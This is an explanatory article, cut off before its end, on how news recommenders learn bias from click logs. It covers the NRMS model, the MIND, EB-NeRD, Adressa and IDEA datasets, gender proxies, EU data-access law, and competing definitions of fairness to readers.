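# Measuring and reducing bias in news recommendation from click logs

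## How a news recommender learns from clicks, and how bias enters

A news recommender is software that selects and ranks articles for each reader of a news site or app. Readers rarely rate news articles, so these systems learn from clicks. The publisher records which articles appeared on each reader's screen and which of them the reader opened, and a model fitted to those records predicts what the reader will open next. Because the model reproduces patterns in past behaviour, it can also reproduce, and sometimes enlarge, unwanted differences. Public research on the problem relies on two large datasets, MIND from Microsoft News and EB-NeRD from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet.

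In this literature, "bias" refers to several distinct faults. Demographic bias is a difference in what the recommender offers to groups of readers, such as women and men. Viewpoint bias is a skew in the political positions shown to readers, either across the whole audience or for individual readers. Bias in the log is a mismatch between the recorded clicks and the interests they are supposed to reveal. A publisher can fix one of these without changing the others.

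### From one impression to the next ranking

A large news site publishes far more articles than a page can hold. When a reader arrives, the system first selects a small set of candidate articles. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) call this step recall in *Personalized News Recommendation*. A ranking model then scores the candidates against the reader's past clicks, and the site displays the highest-scoring ones. An impression is the set of articles displayed on one such occasion, plus any clicks on them. The click log is the stored sequence of impressions.

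A reader has recently opened two football reports and a piece about a film festival. The page displays five articles: a football transfer, a film award, a storm warning, a city election and a recipe. The reader clicks the film award. In the format used in *MIND* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2020), the log entry holds an anonymous reader number, the time, the articles the reader clicked earlier, and the five displayed articles, with the film award marked 1 and the others marked 0. The entry has no field for gender, age or politics.

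That entry can be used directly as a training example, in which the model should score the film award above the other four stories given this reader's history. The click is also added to that history, so film news will probably rank a little higher on the next visit.

### NRMS, a standard model

*Neural News Recommendation with Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced NRMS, a model that later papers commonly use as a baseline. It takes only titles as input. Each word becomes a list of 300 numbers. A self-attention layer then replaces each word's list with a weighted mixture of the lists for all the words in the title, so the numbers for "Rockets" change when "Bulls" is also in the title. Another layer gives each word a weight, since some words, such as "NBA", are more informative than others, such as "2018". The weighted sum of the words' lists is the article vector,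 $r$.

The same two operations then run one level up, over articles instead of words. The vectors of the articles a reader has clicked mix with one another, each gets a weight, and their weighted sum is the user embedding, $u$, the list of numbers in which the model summarises the reader's interests. The weights let a weather forecast, which nearly everybody opens, count for less than a basketball report. To score a candidate, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

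$$\hat{y} = u^{T} r$$

This dot product is large when the candidate's vector points the same way as the reader's.

Training adjusts the model until clicked articles get higher scores than unclicked ones. For each clicked article, the procedure draws $K$ unclicked articles at random from the same impression; Wu and colleagues set $K$ to 4. The scores turn into a probability for the clicked article, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all clicked articles:

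$$p = \frac{\exp(\hat{y}^{+})}{\exp(\hat{y}^{+}) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\hat{y}^{-}_{j})}, \qquad L = -\sum \log p$$

Invented scores for the five articles show the effect.

| Article | Score | Probability | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football transfer | 2.0 | 0.55 | no |
| Film award | 1.0 | 0.20 | yes |
| Storm warning | 0.5 | 0.12 | no |
| City election | 0.0 | 0.07 | no |
| Recipe | −0.5 | 0.05 | no |

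The film award gets a probability of 0.20, no better than a random guess among five, and the loss is 1.59. If an adjustment raised its score to 2.5 and left the other scores unchanged, the probability would rise to 0.53 and the loss would fall to 0.63. Training makes many small adjustments like this to one set of parameters shared by all readers. It treats every 0 the same, whether the reader disliked the election story, had already heard the result, or never scrolled down to it.

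### Scoring a ranking: AUC and nDCG

Researchers judge the finished model on impressions it did not see in training, mostly with two measures. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clicked article scores above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the table, the film award article scores above three of the four unclicked articles, so the AUC is 0.75.

nDCG gives more credit the nearer a clicked article is to the top. A click at rank $i$ earns $1/\log_2(1+i)$, which comes to 1 at the first rank, then 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Dividing the total by the best total attainable puts the result between 0 and 1. The film award, in second place, earns 0.63 out of a possible 1, so nDCG is 0.63.

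AUC and nDCG can disagree. Suppose the reader had clicked two of the five articles. If a model ranks those two first and fourth, four of the six clicked–unclicked pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.67. If it ranks them second and third, four pairs are still in the right order and AUC is the same. But nDCG is 0.88 for the first ranking and 0.69 for the second, because only the first has a clicked article at the top. This difference matters on a page where few people scroll far.

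On MIND, NRMS reached an AUC of 0.678, the highest of the eleven methods that Wu and colleagues compared. This means that, given one clicked and one unclicked article from the same impression, it ranked the clicked one higher about two times in three. AUC treats the recorded clicks as the truth, so any errors or bias in them also affect the score.

### Where the log departs from readers' interests

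Click datasets can leave out most casual visitors, who may be a different sort of person from regular readers. MIND includes only people with at least five clicks in six weeks, and *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) includes only those with between 5 and 1,000 clicks in three weeks. Among the readers in MIND, NRMS and two comparable models generally did better for those with longer click histories, so a group that clicks less will tend to get worse recommendations for that reason alone.

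Click logs are also distorted by what the page displayed. A reader cannot click an article that the recall step left out, so the log records neither a click nor a non-click for it. Recall may also have treated groups differently. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *FairRec* that Microsoft's impression logs already contained gender bias from recall and an early ranking step, before the model under study had ranked anything. A logged list also doesn't always match what the reader saw. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited six months of records from a live news app and found that the logged recommendation lists contained the clicked article only 11.29% of the time, against 9.13% for a baseline drawn from the same dates' candidates. Many of the other clicks came through sources such as headline modules, category tabs and notifications. A model trained on those clicks as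 if they were responses to the recommendation list would be learning partly from clicks made elsewhere in the app.

*DebiasRec* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that click rates on the Microsoft News website in autumn 2019 also varied with placement, falling with lower positions and rising with larger display sizes. Part of this pattern may reflect the quality of the stories, since editors and ranking models put strong stories at the top, and raw click rates cannot separate the two effects. But to the extent that placement itself draws clicks, it introduces error twice. If our reader clicked the film award story because it had the big picture at the top of the page, the click is a misleading label in training, and it then distorts the user embedding as part of the reader's history. NRMS shuffles the order of the articles in each training example to guard against position effects, which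 hides the position from the model but does not remove the clicks that the position produced.

Popularity is another possible source of bias. On EB-NeRD, Kruse and colleagues ranked articles by click count alone, with no personalisation, and got an AUC of 0.597, compared with 0.610 for NRMS. (The winning team in the competition built on the dataset reached 0.886 with a model that used much richer features, so NRMS's score is not an upper limit.) Kruse and colleagues read the result as popularity bias, but it shows only that popularity predicts clicks, which would also be true if everyone had freely chosen the same important story. Click counts don't distinguish that case from one in which editors kept a story at the top all day.

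A model can also concentrate attention on fewer articles than its training data did. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a language model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei Online to write the title of the next article a reader would open. Across 193,815 different starting articles, the articles readers most often opened next had 101,026 distinct titles. The model produced only 20,689 distinct titles, and it repeated one slightly garbled headline 25,840 times. It was more likely to reproduce a title word for word if that title occurred often in the log, though the correlations were moderate, at around 0.3. NRMS cannot fail in quite this way, because it scores existing candidates instead of generating titles.

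### Retraining on the system's own output

When publishers retrain a model, the new training data come from pages that the old model arranged. An article that the old model ranked low collects few clicks, so the next model learns to predict that readers do not want it. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes this loop, in which skewed data produce skewed recommendations, which change what people see and choose, which skews the data further. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that the test data are also skewed, since only recommended items receive feedback. A new model whose recommendations resemble the old one's may therefore look better than it is.

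Most evidence on how much the feedback loop amplifies bias comes from simulation, and little of it concerns news. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury et al., 2020) simulated users of a film service under three recommendation algorithms. Popularity bias grew as the loop repeated, and the effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group, which links bias in the log to a demographic disparity.

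*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used purchase and music-listening records to simulate users. These users took an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals. When the runs were compared at their end, heavier use of recommendations could go with more varied individual consumption. Within each run, however, each person's consumption became less varied over time, for every model and on both datasets. An auditor who measures variety at only one point in time could therefore mistake a decrease for an increase.

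It is unclear how much of this carries over to news. More than 84.5% of the articles in MIND appear in the data for less than two days, so a story can't build up a lead over months as a song can. But the model's association between kinds of title and kinds of reader lasts from one retraining to the next. If the loop is strong in news, it probably affects topics and styles more than single articles.

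### Groups, viewpoints and proxies

Demographic bias can remain even if a publisher removes every effect of placement and selection from its click log. Men might still open more sport stories than women, and a model that predicted clicks perfectly would then still recommend more sport to men. Whether that difference is unfair depends on the definition of fairness.

Viewpoint bias is independent in the same way, and harder to see, because click logs seldom label an article's politics. For that reason, Park drew no conclusions about ideology and measured only the spread of topics and publishers. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) summarises simulations from 2021 that did use political news. Readers whom the system first showed extreme articles later received more extreme ones. Recommendations were least accurate for readers whose views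 differed from topic to topic, and these readers often received articles from only one ideology. A model that has learned from people with more consistent views is poor at predicting what someone who is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration will read.

Through the same mechanism, a model can act on a reader's gender without ever receiving it, so deleting the gender column from the database doesn't prevent this. A history of clicks on sport is a proxy for gender, meaning information from which a sensitive attribute can be inferred. In NRMS, titles about football produce similar vectors, so readers who click on football get similar user embeddings, and more of those readers are men. All readers share one set of parameters, so if most people with football in their history ignore fashion, training lowers the scores of fashion articles for everyone with a similar embedding, including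 men who would have liked them.

Wu and colleagues tested for the effect in *FairRec*, using data from 10,000 Microsoft News readers, of whom 4,228 had stated their gender. They balanced the numbers of men and women and had NRMS rank every article for each reader, to avoid the bias in the displayed sets. They then trained a second model to guess gender from the resulting lists. The second model guessed correctly 70.1% of the time from the top ten articles, 63.1% from the top article alone, and 50% from randomly ranked articles.

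So the lists do contain information about readers' gender. The figure alone does not show that the model went beyond each reader's own interests, because the same result would occur if men who read about football were recommended football. The paper supports that further claim with individual cases. One woman, picked at random, had opened stories about a former baseball player's brain cancer, the search for an Oscars host, and Miss Universe winners. NRMS gave a Golden Globes story a score of 0.87 and two American football stories 0.24 and 0.20. Wu and colleagues think she may have liked football and that the football stories may have scored low because mostly men click on them. That is possible, but one article about a baseball player's illness is weak evidence of an interest in football coaching vacancies, so we cannot tell from her log.

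Outside news, *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports guessing gender from recommendation lists with up to 76.4% accuracy on the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M. About 72% of the people in that dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would be nearly as accurate on the full data. The occupation result is more informative, because 21.4% of guesses were correct among twenty-one categories, while random guessing would get about 5% right.

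Proxies can also turn a demographic difference into a political one. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts with male-coded and female-coded profiles on YouTube and recorded the political videos the site recommended. The two sets of accounts received different mixes of issues, ideological leanings and political figures. A simple collaborative-filtering model, which recommends to each user what similar users chose, reproduced the gap.

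## Checking what a click dataset records and leaves out

The gender test in *FairRec* relied on readers who had stated their gender. MIND has no gender field, so a researcher cannot repeat the test on it. Similar gaps prevent researchers from answering other fairness questions, so an audit should start by checking which fields a dataset has and which readers those fields cover.

### A MIND record

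MIND keeps impressions in one file and articles in another. Each impression has five fields, and Microsoft's documentation gives this sample:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impression ID | 91 | Number of this impression |
| User ID | U397059 | Anonymous code for the reader |
| Time | 15 November 2019, 10:22:32 | When the impression took place |
| History | Six article IDs | Articles the reader clicked earlier, in order of time |
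| Impressions | Seven article IDs, each ending in 1 or 0 | Displayed articles, with 1 for a click |

Two of the seven articles end in 1, so this reader clicked on those two. Microsoft unlinked the user ID from its production system, which protects readers but also prevents researchers from contacting them to ask their age or politics.

Microsoft shuffled the displayed articles in MIND before release. Ekstra Bladet also shuffled the lists in EB-NeRD, which Kruse and colleagues describe as a way to remove positional bias. The first article in a list was therefore not necessarily the top story on the page. Neither dataset has another field for position, which limits how far researchers can later correct for placement.

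The article file lists each story's title, abstract, category, subcategory and web link. One sample entry, "PGA Tour winners", has the category sports, the subcategory golf and a one-sentence abstract. The file also lists entities, which are the people, organisations and places mentioned in the title and abstract, and links each to its entry in the public database Wikidata.

Microsoft left the body of each article out of MIND for licensing reasons. Microsoft News carries stories from many outlets, but the dataset does not record the original publisher, so researchers cannot label an article's politics by its publisher. Publication times are also missing, so *On the Overlooked Significance of Underutilized Contextual Features in Recent News Recommendation* (2021) had to drop article freshness from its experiments on MIND.

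### How Microsoft built MIND, and what it released

To build MIND, Microsoft randomly sampled 1 million readers who clicked at least five times between 12 October and 22 November 2019. The full dataset has 161,013 articles, 15,777,377 impressions and 24,155,470 clicks, according to Wu and colleagues. Each impression is a visit to the homepage, so MIND does not record which links readers saw at the foot of an article.

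The first four of the six weeks supply only click histories, so a researcher can see what people clicked but not what else was on the page. The fifth week, 9 to 15 November, is for training, with its last day set aside for validation (choosing a model's settings). The sixth is for testing. Only about 4.9 million of the 15.8 million impressions, less than a third, therefore include a list of displayed articles.

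Microsoft also withholds the clicks for the test week, so only the first of the two released weeks of impressions has click labels (*Topic-Centric Explanations for News Recommendation*, 2023). Click rates calculated from the public files therefore cover only seven days in November 2019. The larger public version has 2,609,219 labelled impressions from 750,434 readers. The smaller one, MIND-small, has 230,117 impressions from 94,057 readers, though Microsoft describes it as a sample of 50,000. The training and validation files may each hold a separate sample. A result "on MIND" can come from any of these versions, so an audit needs to name the one it used.

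The papers and documentation also leave out how Microsoft News chose the articles to display. *Do you MIND?* (Vrijenhoek, 2023) measured how much that choice matters by comparing article categories at successive stages. Its impressions come from the validation day, when the average list had 37 articles.

| Category | All articles | Displayed | Clicked | Top eight from NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
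| News | 30.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| Sports | 31.4% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Lifestyle | 4.4% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| Finance | 5.8% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

The share of news falls by about eight percentage points between the full catalogue and the NRMS recommendations, but seven of those eight points are lost in Microsoft's earlier selection step, before NRMS ranks anything. An auditor who compared the recommendations with the catalogue alone would wrongly attribute the whole drop to NRMS. However, the first column appears to count each article once, while the displayed column counts an article every time it appeared, so a few lifestyle stories that the site showed very often could account for much of the difference between the two columns.

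Vrijenhoek also found that no reader's first and last appearances in the validation data were more than 23 hours and 20 minutes apart, as expected for a file that covers a single day. Two years later, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) wrote that MIND's user IDs reset after 24 hours, probably because of this one-day file. That conflicts with how Microsoft built the dataset, giving each sampled reader one code and attaching weeks of earlier clicks to it. A researcher who believed the claim would wrongly treat the click histories as one day's reading.

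### Adressa and EB-NeRD

Adressa comes from Adresseavisen, a local newspaper in Trondheim, Norway, and covers January to March 2017. Each basic record describes one reader opening one page, and its fields include the time, the seconds of active reading, the device and the reader's location. The dataset does not list articles that the site displayed and the reader ignored, so an auditor cannot tell whether a group of readers passed over political news or never saw any.

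The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists geography as Adressa's only sensitive attribute. The location comes from the reader's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), so it shows where someone connected, which may not be where they live. *An Educational News Dataset for Recommender Systems* (Xing, Mohallick and colleagues, 2020) presents a cleaner version of Adressa for teaching, with the 1,000 most active readers and nine fields, none of which is location.

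Published figures for Adressa are unreliable, so an auditor should recount them. The comparison tables in the MIND and EB-NeRD papers both list Adressa as having 3.08 million readers and 48,486 articles. Xing and colleagues give about 2 million readers and 13,000 articles for the same three months. For the one-week version, the fairness survey gives about 15 million readers, but the dataset's official page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) gives 15,514. The page uses a point as the thousands separator ("15.514"), which may have caused the error.

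EB-NeRD is newer and has many more fields. It covers 27 April to 8 June 2023, with 1,103,602 readers, 125,541 articles and 37,966,985 impressions. (Kruse and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists the 37,966,985 as clicks, beside 24 million for MIND, but it should be compared with MIND's 15.8 million impressions.) Its impression lists contain articles the site registered as visible on the reader's screen, so an unclicked article in EB-NeRD is better evidence of a lack of interest than one in MIND. Impressions come from article pages as well as the front page, and a field records which. Reading time and scroll depth show whether someone who clicked went on to read.

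EB-NeRD is also the only one of the three datasets with gender and age. Both come from profiles that account holders chose to fill in. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report 7% coverage for gender and 3% for age, which Ekstra Bladet released in ten-year bands. If the 7% refers to readers, that is about 77,000 people, far more than *FairRec* had. But they are an unusual group. Kruse and colleagues drew a sample of 200,000 readers, including 50,000 account holders, for an extra evaluation in the competition built on the dataset. Of the 33,434 who had disclosed their gender, 85% were men. Any gender comparison on EB-NeRD describes only the readers who disclosed their gender, and the rest may behave differently.

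Postcodes come from the same profiles. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek suggest combining postcodes with other data to estimate readers' social and economic position, but Ekstra Bladet replaced each postcode with one of five types of area, such as "big city" or "rural district". These categories allow little more than a rough comparison of urban and rural readers.

### Smaller datasets with more about each reader

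Researchers who need data on readers' political views have had to recruit the readers themselves. *NeMig* (2023) combines a collection of German and English articles about migration with data from online studies of 3,432 people in Germany and 3,000 in the United States. Participants first marked which of ten articles seemed worth reading, and those choices became their click history. They then gave demographic details and answered questions about their political attitudes. Because the click histories come from a survey, they may differ from what the same people would click when reading news in daily life.

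In *IDEA*, Heitz, Mattis and colleagues recorded something closer to ordinary reading. They paid 593 volunteers in the United Kingdom to use a news app for two weeks in late 2023. The app showed each person 26 articles a day from six outlets, including the BBC and the Guardian, and recorded each article's position. In the first week, 24 of the 26 positions held randomly chosen articles, so an article in third place was no more appealing, on average, than one in twentieth. This makes the effect of placement much easier to measure than on a page that editors arranged. The participants also reported their gender, age, political position and interests.

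IDEA's drawback is its small size, with 34,890 article openings compared with MIND's 24 million clicks. Its participants were volunteers, about two-thirds of them women, and were probably better educated and more interested in politics than a random sample would be. A study of this size can detect a large difference between women and men, but splitting 593 people by gender, age and politics at once leaves very few in each group.

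The table sets common fairness questions against the four datasets that cover general news.

| Question | Field needed | MIND | Adressa | EB-NeRD | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do women and men get different recommendations? | Gender | No | No | Some account holders | Yes |
| Do age groups? | Age | No | No | Some account holders | Yes |
| Do people in different places? | Location | No | City, from IP address | Five area types, some account holders | All in the UK |
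| Do people with different politics? | Reader's political position | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did readers ignore a story, or never see it? | Displayed but unclicked articles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did placement draw the clicks? | Display position | Shuffled | No | Shuffled | Yes |
| How likely was the site to show this reader this story? | Propensity | No | No | No | No, but many positions are random |
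| Do recommendations match what readers say they want? | Stated interests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do recommendations favour one political side? | Viewpoint label | No | No | No | No |
| Can a researcher add viewpoint labels? | Full text | Dead links | Disputed | Yes | Links only |

No dataset in the table has viewpoint labels, so every study of political balance has to create its own. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for testing diverse recommendations, uses the sentiment of articles and the political parties they mention. These are workable substitutes for viewpoint labels, but an article that mentions a party may be praising or attacking it.

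### New releases in 2025 and 2026

No public click log on the scale of MIND or EB-NeRD, but with better information about readers, seems to have appeared since 2024. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, list the public datasets available that year, which include plista, in German, and NPR, in Portuguese, as well as MIND, Adressa, EB-NeRD and IDEA. NPR comes from the Brazilian media group Globo. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses it, along with EB-NeRD, because it has a lot of political and economic news. NPR has 1.16 million readers but only 1.4 million impressions, about 1.2 each on average, and most of its categories are abbreviations for Brazilian states.

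Several newer datasets sound relevant from their names but do not appear to record clicks. *iNews* (2025) pairs news items with people's emotional responses and detailed profiles of those people, and is not a click log. *News Recommendations Dataset* (Chayan, 2026) contains 1,999 headlines with newspaper names and categories, and its description mentions no readers.

POPROX, the live research platform that Higley and colleagues run, may be a more useful development. Since January 2025 it has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. The subscribers have agreed to take part in research, and they rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. The team had found no public dataset with this information. Researchers can test a recommender on these readers directly and ask them questions. But POPROX started with too few clicks to train a model, so the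 team trained NRMS on MIND and applied the model, with whatever it had learned from Microsoft News readers in 2019, to the new headlines.

### Whose behaviour the logs describe

The activity threshold can distort a comparison between groups even if every included reader's gender is known. Suppose a site has 100,000 female and 100,000 male visitors, and 20,000 of the women and 40,000 of the men click at least five articles. The dataset will have two men for every woman, and its women will be the most active fifth of the female audience. An auditor who found equal accuracy for the two groups would have learned nothing about the other 80,000 women, about whom a ranking model has the least data. Microsoft also dropped impressions from readers with no earlier clicks, which removes first-time visitors from the test. Without a gender field, nobody can tell how far MIND departs from the site's real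 audience.

The kind of site also matters. Microsoft News aggregates stories from other publishers, while Ekstra Bladet and Adresseavisen write their own. Kruse and colleagues doubt that results from one kind of site carry over to the other, since both the articles and the reading habits differ. The lower AUC of NRMS on EB-NeRD is consistent with this, though language, date and logging also changed between the two tests. For work on viewpoints, an aggregator offers a range of outlets, but MIND does not name them, and a single newspaper offers only the range of opinion its editors print. Ekstra Bladet is a tabloid, and only 28,000 of EB-NeRD's 125,000 articles are in the news category. In MIND, politics makes up 17% of the news items, or about 5% of all articles.

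MIND is less useful for studying viewpoints now than it was at release, because it provides the full articles only through links, and many of those are dead. In 2023, *Topic-Centric Explanations* could still add article bodies to its data. *Addressing Cold Start For next-article Recommendation* (2025) deleted the links because so many no longer worked. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report that by May 2025 the links in both MIND and Adressa had stopped working. Earlier descriptions of Adressa list the article body as part of the dataset, so a researcher should check the files. Researchers starting with MIND today have to judge an article's position from its title and abstract, which average about 12 and 43 words, compared with 585 for the body. They also cannot check viewpoint labels that an earlier team based on the full text, unless that team kept a copy.

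The stories in MIND are seven years old, and those in Adressa are nearly ten. MIND has no headlines about the Covid-19 pandemic, and a model trained on it learns which readers like which political names from autumn 2019 data. The datasets also cover unusually calm periods. Ekstra Bladet chose its six weeks to avoid elections and holidays, and according to van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, none of the most-used datasets covers a significant election. They cite a study which found that Ekstra Bladet's own recommender increased the amount of soft news people read during a Danish general election, an effect that an audit on the public data could not have detected.

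### Legal routes to better data

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek examined how far these gaps shape research. They found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model. Of these, 98 used MIND, 31 used Adressa and 9 used EB-NeRD, which was released only in 2024. More than half of these models were therefore tested on readers about whom nothing is known except their clicks. They also compared the datasets with what legal and journalism scholars ask of a diverse recommender, such as exposing people to opposing views or serving minorities as well as the majority. They conclude that the public data mainly support systems that predict short-term clicks.

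Their argument for state action starts from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Under it, states must do more than refrain from censorship. They must also make sure that the public can receive diverse perspectives. Commercial publishers have little reason to pay for datasets that others will use, and one good dataset would not be enough, because parties, issues and social groups differ between countries and change over time. So van Drunen and Vrijenhoek look to public law, and find that three European Union laws on access to data fall short:

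- The Data Governance Act promotes the reuse of data held by public bodies but exempts public service broadcasters.
- The Data Act creates access rights for connected devices and for public authorities, and neither covers a news site's click log.
- Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from large platforms to assess the effects of their recommenders, but probably not to develop alternatives.

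That last limit matters less to an auditor than to a developer, since an auditor wants to assess an existing recommender. The restriction to large platforms matters more, because it would ordinarily exclude a newspaper's own website. An outsider who wanted Ekstra Bladet's unshuffled lists would still need the newspaper to agree to share them.

The European Commission has also offered €8 million for a "media data space" where organisations could voluntarily share content and audience data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek expect this to help establish common formats and make it easier to test one model on several datasets. They doubt that pooled clicks would make good training data, because people behave differently on differently designed pages.

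Their preferred remedy is for public service broadcasters to publish datasets, alone or through the European Broadcasting Union. Broadcasters have varied content, several already run recommenders, and some have a legal duty to give the public diverse information. The proposal is sensible but would be voluntary, since public broadcasting is mainly a national matter and no EU law requires such a release. Broadcasters would also need to decide how much to reveal about readers from small or marginalised groups, a privacy risk that the two researchers acknowledge. Their list of what a good dataset should contain, which runs from article viewpoints to readers' political leanings, omits display position and propensity. A broadcaster that followed it exactly could publish a dataset that shows which groups read what, but not whether they read it out of interest or because of how it was displayed.

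## Deciding what counts as unfair

Even if a broadcaster published a dataset with every reader's gender and every article's position, an auditor would still have to decide which differences between readers' recommendations are unfair. Suppose sport makes up 60% of men's reading on a news site and 30% of women's. A recommender that follows those habits puts six sport stories in a man's ten-item list and three in a woman's. This is fair under one common definition, because both groups get the mix they like to read, but unfair under another, because the lists differ by gender.

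Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 47 studies that tried to make recommenders fair to their users. They sorted the goals into three main types (equal accuracy across groups, recommendation parity and neutral representation) and put the remaining custom definitions in a separate group. A largely separate line of research aims for lists that match each reader's interests.

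### Definitions for readers

Equal accuracy means that the recommender predicts one group's clicks as well as another's. An auditor scores each reader's list, for example with nDCG, averages the scores within each group and takes the difference:

$$\left|\,\overline{\mathrm{nDCG}}_{\text{women}}-\overline{\mathrm{nDCG}}_{\text{men}}\right|$$

A result of zero meets the condition, even if the lists differ greatly. The choice of score matters. If the auditor used the share of ten recommended articles that a reader opened, someone who opens only two articles a day could never score above 0.2. A group with many such readers would look badly served even by a perfect recommender.

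A publisher can also close the gap between groups without helping anyone. Ekstrand and Pera (2022) point out in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* that users do not compete with each other for good recommendations. If the average nDCG is 0.40 for men and 0.35 for women, making men's lists worse until they also score 0.35 would close the gap but improve no woman's list. An audit should therefore report the change in each group's score as well as the gap.

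Recommendation parity concerns the lists and ignores clicks. Every article $v$ must be as likely to appear in a woman's list $L$ as in a man's:

$$P(v \in L \mid \text{woman}) = P(v \in L \mid \text{man})$$

An auditor can measure how far a system falls short by averaging the absolute difference between the two probabilities across all articles. Vassøy and Langseth distinguish this strict version from looser ones that compare groups of articles, or only overall averages. If men and women each get five sport stories, but men's are about football and women's are about gymnastics, the lists have parity by category but not by article.

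Neutral representation applies a similar condition to the user embedding. A classifier that tries to predict gender from the embedding must do no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5). An embedding that holds no information about gender produces parity if the model ranks the same candidates for everyone and uses nothing else about the reader, because the lists then cannot differ systematically by gender.

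However, parity does not require neutrality. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) trained classifiers to guess gender and age from embeddings and from recommendation lists, using film ratings from MovieLens. The AUC from the lists approached 0.5, which is chance level, while the AUC from the embeddings was still around 0.6. The embedding score is therefore only an upper limit on how much gender influences the recommendations.

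The same experiments showed that failing a parity test does not prove that a model has learned a stereotype. Recommenders usually leave out items that the person has already seen. If more men than women have read a report on the cup final, a system that offers it to everyone who has not read it will show it to more women. Vassøy and colleagues observed this effect with a recommender that offered the most popular items and had no information about gender.

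The remaining definition compares each reader's list with that reader's own past. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Steck, whose example was someone who had watched 70 romances and 30 action films and could reasonably expect about 70% romance in the recommendations. Let $p(g)$ be the share of topic $g$ in a reader's history and $q(g)$ its share in the list. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

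$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{g} p(g)\,\log\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

For a reader whose history is 60% sport, a list with six sport stories out of ten scores 0, and one with nine scores 0.31. With ten, the share of other news is zero and the formula divides by zero, so researchers commonly mix 1% of the history's shares into the list's, which gives 1.54. A model that ranks by click probability alone may fill every place with the reader's favourite topic in this way. Most systems correct this by re-ranking, typically among the model's top 100 candidates, with a weight that sets how much relevance to give up for a closer match to the reader's history.

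### The sport example under each definition

To compare the definitions, we assume that each man would open six sport stories and four others if the site offered them, and that each woman would open three sport stories and seven others. We also assume that, within each category, the recommender always picks the stories a reader would open before it picks any others. The table shows how many of the ten recommended articles a reader would open.

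| Lists | Sport stories: men / women | Wanted articles: men / women | Equal accuracy | Parity in sport | Matched interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 6 / 3 | 10 / 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal | 5 / 5 | 9 / 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Exaggerated | 8 / 1 | 8 / 8 | Yes | No | No |

The recommender cannot match both groups' interests and also give them equal numbers of sport stories. It can combine parity with equal accuracy, but both groups then get fewer articles they want. If half of each group gets four sport stories and the other half gets five, men and women both average 8.5 wanted articles, 1.5 fewer than with matched lists. Parity also doesn't determine how many sport stories each group should get. Lists with no sport would satisfy it, although men would then want only four of their ten articles.

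The exaggerated lists widen the gap from three sport stories to seven, but the two groups' accuracy is still identical. A recommender can therefore amplify a stereotype and pass an audit that only checks whether accuracy is equal.

Real readers vary more than this. An average of 60% could come from some men who read only sport and others who read none. Because parity compares group averages, a system could meet it while sending the sport stories to men who don't want them. Matching interests protects a man who dislikes sport, because his target comes from his own history.

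### Whether clicks show what readers want

Vassøy and colleagues trace disagreements over fairness to whether researchers believe the data are accurate or biased. They give the example of career recommendations, where old records may show divisions between men's and women's jobs that have since narrowed. Where differences between groups have been more stable, they think it may make more sense to trust the data and aim for equal performance across groups. A news site carries some material where group differences have narrowed and some where they have been more stable.

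The clicks may mislead because women's 30% is a share of the stories they opened from the pages they saw. If the site showed women fewer sport stories, or placed those stories lower, it helped produce the figure, and each retraining can reinforce it. Stereotypes also shape readers' habits, and a sports section may attract fewer women because it covers mostly men's teams. Matched lists would then preserve a pattern that women might not have chosen under other conditions.

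On the other hand, clicks are choices made by actual people. Replacing two articles that a woman wants with two sport stories, because men read more sport, makes her list worse in order to even out a difference between groups. *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems* (2022) describes matching recommendations to a person's history as a form of fairness, in which the system respects all of that person's interests. But Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that old preferences may no longer apply, and that matching can reduce variety for someone whose history covers a single topic.

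An experiment could help to resolve the factual part of this dispute. Suppose a site showed men and women the same random selection of stories, in random positions, for several weeks, and sport then made up 50% of men's clicks and 40% of women's. The gap would have fallen from 30 percentage points to 10, which would suggest that different displays had produced most of the original gap. Matched lists based on the new figures would hold five sport stories for men and four for women. The IDEA study has data of roughly this kind, though from few people.

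Other evidence would also help:

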